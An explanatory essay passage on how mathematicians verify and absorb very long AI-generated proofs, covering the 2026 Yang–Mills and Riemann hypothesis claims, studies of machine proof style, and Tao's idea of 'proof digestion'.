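OpenAI released far more mathematics in October than anyone could read quickly. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes hundreds of manuscripts from a wide range of fields in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), and he thinks many of the results are correct. Counts differ, partly because some cover manuscripts and others cover problems. A figure of 372 problems has circulated, while the newsletter Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. Nobody has published a survey of how many of the manuscripts specialists have read, so the release is better evidence about the supply of proofs than about what people can absorb.

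Each manuscript needs a reader who knows the field, and those readers were few even before 2026. Spektrum reports that Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, asked the Lean community in 2020 to check one of his proofs because hardly anyone besides him knew the subject well enough. The check took half a year and confirmed that he was right.

On 26 October OpenAI announced another large result. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the theory makes complete mathematical sense. OpenAI said its model had done so. The model finished the proof in ordinary language on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to the company's announcement, which is quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) on the blog of Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University.

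OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem and left Lean to check the steps. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work if everyone agrees about what the theorem means, but Woit and the committee don't. The official description of the prize problem rules out a certain weak kind of existence proof unless the prover also establishes further properties of the theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI's result is this weak kind, so it does not solve even the existence half of the problem. The committee thought it did. The two sides disagree about what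 the constructed object is and whether it has the properties that matter. Neither side says Lean made a mistake, and checking more code won't settle the dispute.

The committee released the 1,147 pages after complaints about secrecy. Woit remained unimpressed, writing in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs. He is a severe critic of the announcement and had only looked through the material, so his view of the ideas deserves less weight than his specific point about the problem statement.

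This proof, too, builds on human work, in this case techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, readers mainly face a very long argument of a kind that somebody once understood. That is still a serious difficulty, since few people learned Balaban's methods even when he explained them himself.

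### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, mathematicians can say much more precisely how many prime numbers there are below any given number. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a figure of 250,000 pages that also circulated was a joke, for which he apologised.

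Verification took a day. The organisations that maintain Lean and mathlib, its main library of mathematics, confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as it is stated in mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

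Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof yet. That includes Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had only a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. But he did more than watch, and he seems to understand parts of the argument and the plan that connects them. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a timeline of mathematical steps that he published, and he could name a specific idea that Claude had contributed, about how long to make one chain of operations. He has promised a proper explanation.

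His case is a real-life example of what the trials of language models tried to find out, namely what a person keeps after working with a much stronger assistant. He worked with Claude for about six weeks. His first detailed explanation should be better evidence of how much he absorbed than his announcement was.

A person could read the whole proof in a lifetime. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through 17 million lines in about 16 years, and through the Navier–Stokes code in about seven months. But nobody could remember 16 years of reading well enough to see how it fits together, and Lean code spells out many details that a mathematician would skip. To understand the proof, people will need a shorter account of it, if one exists.

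People may also come to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true from a different proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians were still checking the draft when Understanding AI reported on both proofs. If Masullo's proof holds up, at least one person will be able to explain a proof of the hypothesis from beginning to end.

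### Human proofs that were hard to take in

Mathematicians had trouble absorbing some proofs long before language models wrote any. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. The proof relied on a large body of concepts he had invented, and few people could follow it. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with him in Kyoto and concluded that a crucial step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal based at his own institute published the papers in 2021, but most specialists elsewhere still don't accept the proof.

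Mochizuki's case is almost the reverse of Alpöge's. Mochizuki says he understands his proof completely, and for years he could answer any question about it, yet he could not convince leading experts that it was correct. Alpöge's proof is about as certain as a proof can be, but he says he doesn't fully understand it. A Lean version of Mochizuki's papers could settle whether the proof works, but readers would still have to learn his concepts. So even when a human author is willing to explain an insight, others may not come to understand it.

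The proof of the four-colour theorem is closer to the machine proofs. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer checked them all. Haken said in 1978 that the computer could print the complete steps, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko soon asked whether a proof counted as one if no mathematician had surveyed it in full.

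Gamburd points out that people understood the strategy of this proof, including why checking the arrangements was enough, and that the computer's part was tedious but not deep. He says much the same about Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to stack spheres, which a proof assistant verified in 2014. He thinks using a machine matters much only when nobody understands why the theorem is true, and that the Navier–Stokes announcement brought mathematics close to that point.

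Mathematicians do not yet know whether the Riemann proof resembles the proof of the four-colour theorem. If a few ideas reduce the problem to an enormous amount of routine work, they could learn the ideas and leave the rest to Lean, as they left the four-colour theorem's maps to a computer. If the 17 million lines contain hundreds of separate ideas that all matter, learning the proof will be more like learning a new branch of mathematics.

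### How much of the length is necessary

Some of the length of machine proofs appears to be unnecessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's library of Lean proofs with mathlib, which people wrote. One of its measures is how well proofs avoid repetition. An author who needs the same piece of reasoning five times can prove it once and then refer back to it. Mathlib achieves 73 per cent of the shortening possible this way, while OpenAI's proofs achieve only 31 per cent.

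Suppose a fully spelled-out proof has 1,000 steps, and avoiding every repetition would cut it to 600. At mathlib's rate of avoiding repetition, the proof would have 708 steps. At the rate of OpenAI's proofs, it would have 876.

OpenAI's proofs also state many unnecessary intermediate claims. Of these proofs, 40 per cent are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of proofs in mathlib. This is bad for human readers, who normally take a named intermediate claim as a sign that something is worth remembering.

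Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's proofs more often use built-in routines that fill in simple steps. Among proofs that use none of these routines, the figures for shortening are 55 per cent and 86 per cent, so the gap narrows but remains. Mathlib is also a demanding standard, because people wrote the library for reuse. Aryal measured only Lean code, which few people choose to read, and a proof with little repetition might still be very hard to understand.

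*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) had three models write ordinary-language proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models worked in Euclid's order and could use only his definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

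The similarity score for two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, they share two of the five citations and score 0.4. Separate attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.68 against each other but only about 0.37 against Heath. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of the human ones.

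Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For example, a human author who needs to halve an angle might cite the proposition that shows how, while a model might cite the facts that proposition rests on. About half of the models' extra citations were to facts that the human proof relied on indirectly. The machine proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for Heath's.

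If this carries over to research, it would help explain why mathematicians find machine proofs tiring. Experts read quickly by recognising familiar results, and a proof that rebuilds those results from basic facts makes them harder to recognise.

The evidence for a distinct style is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Euclid often uses a definition without mentioning it, whereas the researchers told the models to list everything they used, so some of the difference is only in what was recorded. In about two-thirds of cases, Claude Opus followed the same line of reasoning as Euclid in more or less detail. It took a different route in 27 per cent, compared with only 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Different routes were much more common for propositions with long human proofs. The comparison also used only one human text, and two modern mathematicians might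 well differ from Euclid as much as the models did. It didn't test whether readers found either kind of proof easier to learn from.

### Digesting a proof

Tao divides work on an open problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI has made finding and verifying proofs much faster, so he expects a backlog of proofs that have yet to go through the later stages. Mathematicians have given most of the credit for finding proofs, and he wants them to give more for the later stages, which he calls proof digestion.

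The last stage takes the longest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". The nine authors who simplified the unit distance argument had begun this work within weeks. Tao has done some too, and *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites his July digestion of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomials.

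Tao thinks clear writing is not enough for readers to learn from a proof, and may even get in the way. Models write smoothly, but they often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones only briefly. A human author's text usually shows where she had trouble, for instance in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. Tao recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, very frustrated, and coming to understand how Bourgain thought.

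This agrees with the trials of language-model help, in which people kept what they had worked out themselves. But the effort has to go into the mathematics, since people learn little from finding out that an intermediate claim was useless.

Daniel Litt, one of the nine authors, distinguishes proofs that are hard to follow because they are badly explained from proofs that are simply too long. Better writing would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. The Navier–Stokes paper seems to have mostly the first problem, judging by Gómez-Serrano's hope for a rewrite, and the Riemann proof has at least the second. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a proof's length can look unavoidable until someone finds a new idea that shortens it.

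The physicist Adam Brown expects models to get better at explaining as well as proving. Tao thinks their writing will also improve considerably if they get better at mathematics generally. There is already some evidence for this from First Proof, a project that collects research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In its second round, experts graded four AI systems' solutions to ten problems for correctness and clarity. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed at most minor changes. People had already solved these problems, so the results don't show whether models can explain something that no human has yet understood.

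Models may also help to explain other models' proofs. Woit writes that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. A mathematician can ask such an agent about any step repeatedly, but she would need to check that the explanation matches the code, given what happened with Navier–Stokes. Developers also have less incentive to reward explanation than correctness, because they can use Lean to check a proof automatically and for free, but have no comparable way to check whether a person has understood it. They can train models to write for a weaker reader, but in experiments so far this has made the models somewhat less accurate.

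### Whether a proof needs to be understood

Tao proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that they should regard a proof no human can properly explain as incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete in early December. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede similarly hold that an argument has to be intelligible to count as a proof.

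An obvious reply is that a theorem is useful whether or not anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Any result whose only unproved assumption was the hypothesis became a theorem as soon as the proof of the hypothesis passed checking, and its author doesn't need to understand that proof. Mathematicians have always taken results on trust, and hardly anyone who cites a theorem with a long proof has read all of the proof.

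But someone had usually read the proof and could answer questions about it. A mathematician who needs a slightly different theorem can ask a colleague whether the argument would still work with a weaker assumption. If nobody understands the proof, she would have to ask the machine again, like the verifier in an interactive proof. That might take little time or money in practice, and a mathematician who only wanted the new theorem might not mind.

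She would mind if she wanted an explanation from mathematics. Klainerman says that mathematicians use proofs to validate discoveries, but that the aim is to understand how truths are connected. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of work on language models and formal mathematics, reports that Gowers also emphasises the insight that makes a correct solution intelligible, including the moves that led to it, which finished proofs usually leave out. In July, Tsimerman made the more radical prediction that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose good definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman considers this prediction irresponsible. Good definitions often make a proof short enough to understand, so such a machine might be easier to learn from than one that only proves theorems. But it might instead introduce concepts faster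 than people can learn them.

Klainerman compares two early nineteenth-century mathematicians to show how far a first proof can be from an explanation. There are formulas for solving quadratic equations and equations of the third and fourth degree, but Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists for the general equation of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois related the question to the symmetries among an equation's solutions, which shows why some equations can be solved in this way and others can't. Mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's original proof, and students now learn the theorem from Galois's theory.
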